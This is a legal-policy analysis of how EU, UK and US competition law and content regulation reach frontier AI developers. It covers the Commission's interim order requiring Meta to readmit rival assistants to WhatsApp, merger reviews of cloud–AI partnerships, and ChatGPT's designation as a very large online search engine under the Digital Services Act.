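# Competition Law and Content Regulation as Levers for Governing Frontier AI Developers

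## The two bodies of law and where they touch an AI developer

Competition law limits what powerful firms, and firms acting together, may do to their rivals and customers. Content regulation requires online services to assess, reduce or answer for illegal or harmful material. Legislators wrote both with other businesses in mind, but they now apply to frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI division (xAI) that train the most capable general-purpose models. Regulators have ordered Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the EU's rules for online content.

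Competition law and content regulation are attractive tools for steering how companies build and release frontier AI because the laws already exist, experienced authorities enforce them, and the fines can run to billions. But no competition authority has the job of deciding whether a model is safe to train, and content regulators deal with what a service shows its users, which is only part of what people fear from advanced AI. These laws can therefore steer AI development only as a by-product of some other duty, so the details of those duties matter.

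### Agreements, market power and mergers

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, has three branches: agreements between firms, the conduct of a single firm with market power, and mergers.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Price-fixing is the best-known example, but the article also names agreements that limit production, investment or technical development, which matters to AI developers who might want to agree on a slower pace. An agreement can be exempt if it improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it needs to and leaves real competition in place. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains some trade, so American courts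 use two tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain types of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, whatever reasons the parties give. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

Article 102 of the EU Treaty prohibits a firm from abusing a dominant position, meaning market power large enough for it to act largely independently of its rivals and customers. Dominance itself is lawful. The authority has to define a market, show that the firm dominates it, and then show an abuse, such as tying one product to another or refusing rivals access without good reason. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation, which covers similar ground more narrowly. Article 102 also covers unfair prices, whereas a US company that won its monopoly fairly may charge what it likes.

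A company's size alone does not decide a monopoly case. *Transatlantic Perspectives on Digital Platform Governance and Competition Policy* (Mak, 2026) puts Google's share of global search at about 90 per cent. The US Department of Justice won a monopoly ruling against Google in 2024, but the Federal Trade Commission, the other federal antitrust agency, lost its case against Meta a year later.

Merger control differs from both because it lets authorities act before the harm occurs. Under the EU's merger regulation and the US Clayton Act of 1914, they can stop a deal that would seriously harm competition. The EU regulation applies when one company gains control of another, so it fits a takeover better than a minority investment or a long contract for computing power.

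### Rules set in advance

An abuse case starts after the conduct and can last for years. The Commission can act sooner through interim measures, which are temporary orders that bind a company during the investigation, but for a long time it rarely used them. *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes how a few online platforms grew dominant while enforcement procedures moved slowly. The wish for a faster tool was a main reason for a new kind of law that sets duties for certain companies before anyone has proved an abuse.

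The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, imposes such duties on gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is a company that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on its service to reach users. The service has to belong to one of ten types, called core platform services, among them search engines, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it meets all of these thresholds:

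- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service on offer in three or more member states;
- at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for that service, in each of the last three years.

A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller one after a market investigation. Once the Commission has listed a service, the gatekeeper has six months to comply. For instance, it may not rank its own products above rivals' or combine personal data from several services without consent. Where a duty is vague, the Commission can issue a specification decision, which is binding and spells out how the gatekeeper must comply.

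Under the DMA, the Commission no longer has to define a market, prove dominance or demonstrate harm. This saves years but reduces flexibility, according to *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics that argues against early regulation of AI markets. Articles 101 and 102 are slow to enforce but open-ended, so they can be applied to new technologies. The DMA relies on a 2022 list of services that names neither chatbots nor AI models. According to Mak, the Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft in September 2023 and Booking.com in May 2024, in each case because of older services.

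Under Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity where it has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The authority then writes conduct requirements for that company, whereas the EU's Digital Markets Act applies one set of obligations to every gatekeeper. In October 2025 the authority gave the status to Google for general search, and to Apple and Google for their mobile platforms.

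### Rules for online content

The EU's main law on content regulation is the Digital Services Act (DSA), also from 2022. It sorts online intermediaries into tiers, from mere carriers of data up to very large online platforms and search engines. The top tier carries the strictest duties and covers services with at least 45 million average monthly EU users that the Commission has designated. Mak describes the DSA as procedural regulation. Other laws define what is illegal, and the DSA makes a service explain what it removed and why.

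The final text of the Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires the very large services to assess systemic risks, meaning risks to society from a service's design or use, such as the spread of illegal content or negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and mental well-being. They must do this every year and before deploying any function "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. They must then adopt reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find. The Act's examples include age checks, prominent labels on deepfakes, and testing and adapting algorithmic systems. An independent auditor checks compliance at least once a year, at the company's expense, and the Commission can order the company to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain them.

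The statute's most promising provision for AI safety is the duty to assess before deployment. It is close to a release gate, but the company does the assessment itself and can deploy without anyone's permission.

The United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023* has a narrower target. It focuses on illegal content and content harmful to children, and the communications regulator Ofcom enforces it, according to *Online Safety Act receives Royal Assent* (2023), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer. The first duties, on illegal material, took effect in March 2025, as HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025) records. The Act covers search services and "user-to-user" services, where people encounter what other users post. Ofcom has indicated that both categories can include chatbot functions, although a chatbot does not obviously fit either. The point came up in the House of Lords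 in September 2025, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament.

The United States has little content regulation, for two reasons. The first is that the First Amendment bars government from restricting most speech, including much that is false or harmful. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform's choices about which posts to show can count as protected expression. The second is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which limits private lawsuits by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. That protection made sense for forums and social networks, but it fits chatbots badly because they compose their answers themselves.

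### The four layers of an AI developer's business

An AI developer buys inputs, trains a model, distributes it and answers for its outputs. Competition law and content regulation apply unevenly to these four activities.

A developer's inputs are mainly chips, data and capital, and of the two bodies of law, competition law is the main one that applies to them. The sums are large enough to explain the authorities' interest. In 2024 Bruegel estimated that one computing system Meta was building, with 350,000 Nvidia processors at about $30,000 each, would cost more than $10 billion. Young developers met such costs through deals with cloud companies, which supplied computing power in return for access to the newest models. Authorities can examine those deals as agreements or, where control changes hands, as mergers. Forcing a supplier to share is much harder. Under Article 102 a rival can demand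 access to an essential facility, but Bruegel points out that the doctrine does not apply to AI hardware, since no single company is the only source. Copyright and privacy law are the main limits on the use of data, though the DMA's limits on combining personal data could also restrict a gatekeeper that wants to train an assistant on what people do in its other services.

Competition law and content regulation barely cover training. Neither specifies how a developer must train a model, what to test it for, or when to stop. The EU's AI Act does regulate training. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and respect EU copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

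Competition law can still affect training indirectly. If several developers agreed to pause it, that would be an agreement about output and technical development, and Article 101 and section 1 of the Sherman Act apply to agreements whether or not anyone is dominant. Article 102 and section 2 require market power, and whether any model developer has it is disputed. Bruegel expected rising training costs to keep newcomers out. ICLE replies, in effect, that OpenAI and Anthropic would have been unlikely to rise as they did if the big platforms had been able to extend their dominance into AI. ICLE also notes that one person gains little directly when another uses the same model, so the tendency towards a single winner is weaker than in social networks. That is a fair point about who leads today, but it is weaker evidence that the next entrant could afford to catch up. If ICLE is right, competition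 law restricts developers who cooperate more than any one of them acting alone, which would be a problem for anyone who hopes they will cooperate on safety.

Competition law has its strongest effect on distribution. A model reaches people through phones, browsers, search engines, office software and messaging apps, and gatekeepers own many of these. Their duties to open these products to rivals can help a developer that has no phone or browser of its own, and can bind a developer that has one, such as Google. ICLE cites measures that require Google to make key Android functions work with other companies' AI services. The reasoning is that those services could not otherwise compete with Google's own assistant, Gemini. A developer that offers only a standalone assistant may fall outside the DMA unless the assistant fits one of the ten types of service the Act lists.

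Outputs fall mostly under content regulation. The DSA and the Online Safety Act apply to a service and what appears on it. They affect the model behind the service only indirectly, but the effect can be substantial. If a chatbot gives minors dangerous advice, its provider can add an age check or a filter, but it may also have to retrain the model, and the DSA's wording on adapting algorithmic systems is broad enough to cover that. A duty about outputs can therefore affect training, but only after the model exists and for the risks the statute lists.

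### What a breach can cost

Most of these laws cap fines at a share of the company's turnover. In EU antitrust law, the power to fine comes from Regulation 1/2003 (European Commission, 2021). Article 23(2) caps the fine at 10% of total turnover in the business year before the decision, according to the Commission's page on fines. The other caps are in Article 30 of the DMA, Article 74 of the DSA and Schedule 13 of the Online Safety Act. The last column shows the caps for an imaginary company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion.

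| Law | Maximum fine | Share of what | Cap at €10 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU antitrust (Articles 101 and 102) | 10% | Total turnover, preceding business year | €1 billion |
| DMA | 10% | Total worldwide turnover, preceding financial year | €1 billion |
| DMA, repeat breach | 20% | The same | €2 billion |
| DSA | 6% | Total worldwide annual turnover, preceding financial year | €600 million |
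| Online Safety Act | 10% or £18 million, whichever is greater | "Qualifying worldwide revenue", latest complete accounting period | Depends on the service's share of revenue |

The 20% rate applies only if the gatekeeper commits the same or a similar breach, on the same core platform service, within eight years of an earlier decision against it. A 2019 directive, in its chapter on *Fines and Periodic Penalty Payments*, requires the maximum rate that national competition authorities in the EU can impose for breaches of Articles 101 and 102 to be at least 10%. Each law sets its own cap, so conduct that breaks two of these laws may draw two fines.

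The British cap uses the same 10% as the EU's but can be far smaller, because it applies to "qualifying worldwide revenue". Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025) statement explains that the Act left the regulator to define that term. A minister described the definition in Hansard as revenue from the relevant parts of the regulated service, anywhere in the world. If the imaginary company earned a fifth of its turnover from those parts, the cap would be about €200 million. But if Ofcom holds the provider and other companies in its group jointly liable, the calculation includes all the group's revenue, regulated or not, and the cap returns to €1 billion.

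Chatbots make this harder. In the same debate Viscount Camrose, for the opposition, asked which service's revenue would count if Ofcom fined the provider of an unsafe chatbot, and whether a loss-making chatbot could have negative revenue. The minister's reply did not address either question. Losses don't make revenue negative, because revenue is counted before costs. The first question is difficult when a company gives its assistant away inside a search engine or a phone, because somebody has to decide how much of the revenue the assistant earned. The regulations require a "just and reasonable" split.

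Fines punish past conduct, but the Commission can also impose periodic penalty payments under the DMA and the DSA to make a company change course. These can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day that the company fails to comply. American antitrust law has no cap tied to turnover. The Sherman Act allows criminal fines of up to $100 million for a company, or more where the gain or loss was larger, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their damages.

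## How competition law reaches AI developers: access orders, gatekeeper status and merger control

A competition authority can fine a company, but it can also order a dominant firm to open a product to rival AI developers, place ongoing duties on a gatekeeper, or review a deal between a developer and a large investor. Authorities have gone furthest with access orders, and the most complete example concerns WhatsApp.

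### The WhatsApp order

Companies exchange messages with WhatsApp users through Meta's WhatsApp for Business API. Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, and AI developers used it to offer general-purpose assistants that people could message like any other contact. Luzia arrived in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024 Meta did not charge for the assistants' replies to users' questions. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, takes the dates from the full text of the Commission's decision.

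Meta ended this arrangement on 15 October 2025. Its new terms barred general-purpose assistants from the interface, immediately for new ones and from 15 January 2026 for those already using it. After that, only Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained. The Commission opened an investigation on 4 December 2025 and on 9 February 2026 sent Meta a statement of objections, which sets out the Commission's case before it decides. On 4 March, Meta dropped the ban and began charging for each message instead, at rates from €0.0490 in the cheapest country to €0.1323 in the most expensive, as Schrepel reports.

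Those amounts add up because an assistant sends a message every time it answers. Someone who asked ten questions a day would cost the provider roughly €15 to €40 a month, and most people pay nothing for a chatbot. Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that competitors could not sustain such a fee and that access therefore remained blocked in practice.

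On 9 June 2026 the Commission gave Meta five working days to readmit rival assistants on the terms in force before 15 October 2025, free of charge. Meta had already offered a month of free access from 13 May while the two sides discussed a settlement, so in Schrepel's account the order turned a temporary offer into a requirement. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case or, according to Ribera, June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to the usual antitrust cap and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

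### The two conditions for an interim order

Under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can impose interim measures if it finds an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The law firm Hausfeld notes in *Reaching tipping point* that the Commission had used this power only once before, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

To find a likely infringement, the Commission first had to find that Meta held a dominant position. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appears to have been dominant in consumer communication apps across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. The law firm Steptoe explains that this finding rests on WhatsApp's very large user base and the difficulty of leaving an app that one's contacts use.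 Because the finding concerns messaging, the Commission did not have to show that Meta dominates AI assistants, where it is one competitor among several.

The abuse was harder to establish. Since the Court of Justice's *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant firm that refuses to share its infrastructure breaks the law only under strict conditions, including that the infrastructure is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. WhatsApp probably would not have met that condition, because anyone can open ChatGPT in its own app or on the web. In *Android Auto* (February 2025), however, the Court held that indispensability is not required where a firm developed a platform for third parties to use. It treated the firm's having already given others access as evidence of that purpose.

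The Commission followed *Android Auto*. It asked whether Meta's conduct departed from competition on the merits and could exclude rivals, and it stated that "access does not need to be indispensable". Schrepel analysed 676 Commission decisions and found no other that cites *Android Auto*. He also found that the Commission now treats past access differently. In older cases where a dominant firm cut off an existing customer, from *Commercial Solvents* in 1974 onwards, the Commission weighed the earlier supply within the strict test for refusals, and in *Watch Repair* it held that earlier supply was not enough by itself. In the WhatsApp case, the strict test does not apply because Meta had previously allowed access.

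Before the Commission published the full text of its decision, Steptoe expected the main case to depend on whether access is "genuinely indispensable" to rival assistants. The published decision makes that less likely, unless the EU courts disagree with the Commission about which test applies.

The Commission argued that the harm could be irreparable because newcomers can still challenge large companies in the market for assistants, but the market could "tip" towards Meta before the investigation ended. An assistant that loses access to WhatsApp loses users, and the data and experience that come from serving them. A final decision some years later could restore access but not the lost users. This argument is convincing for small assistants that built their business inside WhatsApp. Zapia, one such provider, stopped operating there on 15 January 2026 and wrote that millions of users had relied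 on it. The argument is weaker for OpenAI, which won most of its audience through its own app and website.

### Meta's arguments

Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp. In a statement quoted by Tech Policy Press, it disputed that the interface is "a key distribution channel for these chatbots", and it pointed to app stores, operating systems, devices, websites and partnerships as other routes, according to a report carried by Euronext. This argument might have won the case for Meta under *Bronner*, but under *Android Auto* alternatives matter only as evidence of how much harm the exclusion can do.

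Meta argued on technical grounds that chatbots had "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", as quoted in Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). The Commission rejected this too, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, which summarised the full decision the day after its publication on 20 October 2026. Meta had made the claim harder to believe by offering in March to carry the same kind of traffic for a fee. But a fee could pay for extra capacity, so the strain may have been real without justifying a ban.

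Dominant firms often argue that a duty to share discourages investment. The Commission replied that Meta "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access" and could not now claim that access harmed its incentives. That reply addresses the interface Meta has already built, but it does less to reassure a company still deciding whether to open a platform to AI developers, because the safest course for that company may be to keep the platform closed from the start.

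The zero price is probably the part of the order most open to challenge. According to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), Meta complained that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" would get a paid product free, at the expense of European businesses that pay. Meta had charged nothing for these replies until October 2025, so the Commission could present its order as a return to the status quo. But Schrepel found no earlier Commission order under Article 102 that set a price of zero. The decision also does not specify what fee Meta may lawfully charge once the order ends.

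Meta appealed to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, described the case as a test of the Commission's rarely used power to impose interim measures. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission order, so the company has to request a suspension separately. One encouraging precedent for Meta is the 2001 case of the data company IMS Health, in which the Court suspended the Commission's interim measures within months. According to Steptoe, the Court found the legal assessment seriously open to doubt and the harm not irreparable, and the Commission then withdrew the order.

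### The same conduct in Italy, Brazil and Turkey

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, acted almost six months before the Commission. It had been investigating Meta since July 2025 over WhatsApp giving Meta AI a more prominent place than competing services, according to AGCM's *A576* (2025). On 25 November it extended the investigation to the new terms, and on 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend them. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright attributes the difference in speed to procedure. For an interim order, the Commission goes through nearly all the steps of a full infringement case, including access to the file and an oral hearing, while national authorities can often skip some of them.

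Meta complied with the Italian order by introducing a pricing scheme for chatbots in Italy. A few weeks later it offered access for a fee elsewhere in Europe, which the Commission treated as equivalent to a ban. An authority that orders access without addressing price can therefore leave rivals with access that few of them can afford.

The Turkish Competition Authority seems to have had this problem in mind. *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026) reports the authority's decision of 14 May 2026, which requires Meta to let rival assistants offer their services on conditions that do not hinder them "de facto and economically". That wording leaves room for a modest fee, but the Commission's order does not.

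In Brazil, the competition authority CADE issued its own interim measures on 12 January 2026, three days before the ban took effect for existing assistants. A federal court suspended the measures shortly afterwards at Meta's request, Norton Rose Fulbright reports. The same change of terms had therefore led to a fee in Italy and a suspended order in Brazil before the Commission sent its objections.

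None of these orders concerned the quality or safety of the assistants that Meta had to readmit. The Commission restored the earlier terms for all general-purpose assistants, so developers that follow Meta's ordinary rules for businesses have the same claim to access regardless of how careful they are.

### Contracts for distribution in American courts

An excluded rival has weaker grounds for demanding access under American law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist can generally choose whom it deals with. An older case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), left an exception for a monopolist that ends a profitable arrangement with a rival, and an American case against Meta over WhatsApp would have had to fit within that exception. The most important American order on AI distribution instead came from a dispute about exclusive contracts.

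In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. His September 2025 remedies also cover generative AI, although he had not found that Google monopolised it. He reasoned that Google could otherwise use the same contracts to secure the same position for its AI assistant. Google may no longer make exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, or require phone makers to carry Gemini in order to license its app store. It can still pay for placement, but in December 2025 the judge limited default agreements to one year, so developers of rival assistants can bid for the position regularly.

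Mehta also ordered Google to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data on how people use its results, and to sell them search results for a limited period. An AI developer can seek to qualify if it plans to compete with Google in search. Access could help AI developers because a chatbot needs current web pages to answer questions about recent events. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, testified at the remedies trial that Google had turned down OpenAI's request for access to its search technology.

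The rise of AI also helped Google. The judge refused the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he described AI companies as better placed to compete with Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states appealed the following month.

xAI tried a similar theory against its own competitor. In August 2025 it and its sister company X sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. They alleged that Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system shut out other chatbots, and that Apple favoured ChatGPT in its App Store rankings. By building the case on an exclusive contract, xAI avoided having to argue that Apple owed it access, which *Trinko* would have made difficult. Apple and OpenAI replied that the deal was not exclusive and that Apple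 was free to add other assistants.

Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the suit in the autumn of 2025, and the parties went on to exchange evidence. His refusal meant only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would underpin the next generation of Apple's own models, including a new version of Siri. The announcement fits poorly with the claim that OpenAI had shut rivals out of the iPhone, though it does not disprove earlier harm. It may also be little comfort to xAI, since one large rival replaced another.

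### Whether OpenAI could become a gatekeeper

Lawsuits of this kind take years, and the Digital Markets Act was meant to avoid them. The Commission did not use it against Meta, even though WhatsApp is a designated service. Steptoe explains that none of the Act's obligations fits the case. The messaging obligation requires Meta to connect WhatsApp with other messaging services, and an AI assistant that answers questions is not a messaging service. The Act worked better in Google's case. In July 2026, the Commission specified Google's obligations in decisions on Android and search data.

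OpenAI could itself become a gatekeeper only if one of its products fits the Act's list of services, which the legislators settled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Commission can update gatekeepers' obligations on its own, within limits, but only Parliament and the Council can add a type of service. The Act required the Commission to consider such changes in a review due by 3 May 2026, and the Commission asked specifically about AI in its consultation in the summer of 2025.

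Without an amendment, the obvious way to bring ChatGPT under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) is through its search function. Under the DMA, a service counts as a search engine if people can use it to look up any subject across more or less the whole web and it returns results "in any format". A written answer with links can satisfy that definition. The Digital Services Act uses nearly the same words, and the Commission has already designated ChatGPT as a search engine under that law. It would be awkward for the Commission to argue the opposite under the DMA, though the earlier designation does not bind it.

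OpenAI easily meets the financial threshold, which requires either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. Its turnover may fall short, but investors valued the company at $500 billion in October 2025. It also appears to meet the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search averaged about 120 million there in the six months to September 2025. The threshold of 10,000 business users is easy for a search engine to meet, because the Act counts the businesses whose websites appear in its index.

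The Commission can presume that a company is a gatekeeper only after the company has passed both user thresholds for three years. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search for paying subscribers on 31 October 2024 and opened it to everyone over the following months. The service's first full year was therefore 2025, and its third will end in December 2027. On these dates, the Commission could not presume that OpenAI is a gatekeeper for search until early 2028.

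The Commission could act sooner through a market investigation. In April 2024 it used one to designate Apple's iPad operating system, which had too few end users to meet the threshold, and in November 2025 it opened investigations into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, which also fell below the thresholds. To designate OpenAI, it would have to show that businesses depend on ChatGPT to reach customers and that OpenAI's position is entrenched and durable. Dependence is becoming easier to show as people use chatbots to choose products, but entrenchment is difficult to show while Google, Anthropic and others compete for the same users. The Act also lets the Commission designate a company that is likely to become entrenched soon and impose a shorter list of obligations on it.

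The Commission might also call ChatGPT a virtual assistant, which is on the list. The Act defines this as software that handles tasks or questions and, on that basis, "provides access to other services" or controls devices. A chatbot that only writes answers falls outside this definition, but one that books a hotel through another company's app comes much closer to meeting it. OpenAI's move towards assistants that act for the user therefore strengthens the case for designation.

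If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI would be subject to the Act's limits on favouring its own products and combining users' data, and would have to share search data with rival search engines on fair terms. These duties would affect its revenue and its relations with publishers and shops. They would not require it to evaluate a model before release or to train it differently, except perhaps to remove a learned preference for OpenAI's own products.

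### Partnerships and hired teams

Merger control could in principle affect a developer more deeply than access orders or gatekeeper status, because it concerns who owns and controls the company. The large cloud companies have invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, and authorities in Europe and Britain examined whether those deals counted as mergers. Most of the reviews ended before the authorities had assessed any effect on competition.

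| Deal | Authority and date | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024 | No merger review | Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | UK Competition and Markets Authority, March 2025 | Did not qualify | Microsoft had influence from 2019 but had not moved on to control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | UK authority, September 2024 | Did not qualify | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small |
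| Google and Anthropic | UK authority, November 2024 | Did not qualify | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | UK authority, September 2024 | Qualified, then cleared | Inflection was not a strong competitor |
| Microsoft and Inflection | European Commission, September 2024 | No decision | EU countries withdrew their requests for a review |

A cloud company can supply an AI developer with computing power, take a share of its revenue and resell its models without the lasting change of control that the EU's merger rules require. British law also covers "material influence", a lower standard. The British authority concluded that Microsoft had acquired such influence over OpenAI in 2019, so it examined whether Microsoft had since gained control. It found that Microsoft had not, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. The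 authority added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

When the authority examined Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, a deal qualified for review if the target had more than £70 million in UK turnover or if the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some market. Anthropic was too young for the deal to pass either size test. In January 2025 Britain added a test based mainly on the buyer's size. A deal can now also qualify if one company has at least a third of a market and more than £350 million in UK turnover, and the other has some link to Britain. A similar investment by Amazon might pass this test, but the authority would still have to show material influence.

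In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission studied the same partnerships without deciding whether they were lawful. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had received rights to consultation and in some cases to control or exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it costly for a developer to switch providers and could give the investor sensitive information about the developer's technology. American law on anticompetitive acquisitions covers partial stakes as well as takeovers, so an authority could still challenge one of these deals if it had evidence of harm.

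Some companies have hired a start-up's staff and licensed its technology instead of buying or investing in it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, including two of its founders, and paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. The British authority treated the team and the licence together as a business that Microsoft had acquired. A company therefore cannot escape British merger control just by not buying the start-up itself. The authority cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few users.

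The Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger, but it was too small for the EU's turnover thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to examine it anyway. In September 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina that member states cannot refer a deal to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. The seven withdrew their requests and the Commission closed the file.

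Similar deals have grown much larger since. Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion in July 2025 to license the technology of the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its leaders. In December 2025 the chip company Nvidia took a licence from its smaller rival Groq and hired its founder, in a deal reportedly worth about $20 billion. Both licences were non-exclusive. In the United States, companies must notify the authorities before large acquisitions of shares or assets, and an exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one normally does not. The authorities can still investigate a deal that the companies did not have to report, but by then the team has moved.

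No merger authority asked in these reviews how OpenAI or Anthropic tested its models, and none had the power to base a decision on that. An authority can attach conditions to a merger, such as a duty to keep supplying rivals, but they must address a loss of competition. The reviews may still have affected how OpenAI is supervised. In July 2024, while authorities were examining its partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. Microsoft said it no longer needed the seat because the new board had made progress. If the reviews influenced that choice, they helped remove an outside observer from the board that oversees OpenAI's safety work.

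## ChatGPT as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act (DSA) (Stanciuc, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). Legislators wrote the Act for intermediaries, which carry, store or locate information that other people supply. ChatGPT composes its own answers, so the Commission based the designation on its web search, the part of the product that most resembles an intermediary.

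### How a chatbot meets the definition

Article 3(j) of the Digital Services Act defines an online search engine, in nearly the same words as the Digital Markets Act, as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format".

ChatGPT meets the search and format requirements fairly easily. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) explains that when ChatGPT classifies a prompt as needing a web search, it draws on outside search providers and content partners and returns a summary with links. Some publishers block it, but Google doesn't cover the whole web either, and the words "in principle" in the definition allow for such gaps. A recital in the EU's AI Act also supports this reading. It describes a chatbot that searches websites, adds the results to its existing data and generates a single answer, and it treats such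 a system as a possible search engine.

It is harder to show that ChatGPT is an intermediary. The DSA recognises three kinds: services that transmit information, services that temporarily copy it, and hosting services, which store it at a user's request. The Act does not specify where search engines belong. Lorente and Gardhouse place them under hosting, because search engines store users' queries and search histories. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the three. But the same uncertainty applies to ordinary search engines, and the Commission still designated Google Search and Bing in 2023.

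OpenAI would also find it awkward to deny that it runs a search engine. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the company has treated ChatGPT as subject to the Act's general rules for search engines in its transparency reports since 2024.

### From user numbers to designation

The threshold of 45 million monthly users is about a tenth of the EU's population. For a search engine, the Act counts people who have submitted a query and seen "information indexed and presented" in response. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search for the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold. That was more than Bing's 119 million but well below Google Search's 364 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services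 Act (DSA)* page now lists 185.6 million for the six months to September.

These numbers cover only OpenAI's search features. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, because the system automatically runs a search on roughly 46 per cent of prompts. The Commission did not need to count every user to reach the threshold.

Deciding how to classify ChatGPT took longer than establishing that it had enough users to qualify. OpenAI first reported a user figure above the threshold in October 2025. That December, a cross-party group in the European Parliament asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, replied in February that the Commission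 aimed to finish by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, but it finished five months after that target.

The alternative was to designate ChatGPT as an online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. A platform stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public. Private conversations don't meet this definition, but Lorente and Gardhouse argue that custom GPTs do. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and can publish for others. The number of people in the EU who use them is unknown.

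Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the platform label would have benefited OpenAI. Platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload, so the label would have implied that a model's output is other people's material. The benefit would probably have been modest, because Article 6 of the DSA protects a host only for information that a user provided and asked it to store. A court could still treat the model's answers as OpenAI's own, whatever label the Commission chose.

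The new duties begin around the turn of the year 2026–27. Under Article 33(6), they apply from four months after the Commission notifies the company, so the exact day depends on when OpenAI received its notification. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as "by January 2027". News reports disagreed about the date. The summary of Stanciuc's article miscounts it as the end of November 2026, although the article itself gives OpenAI four months.

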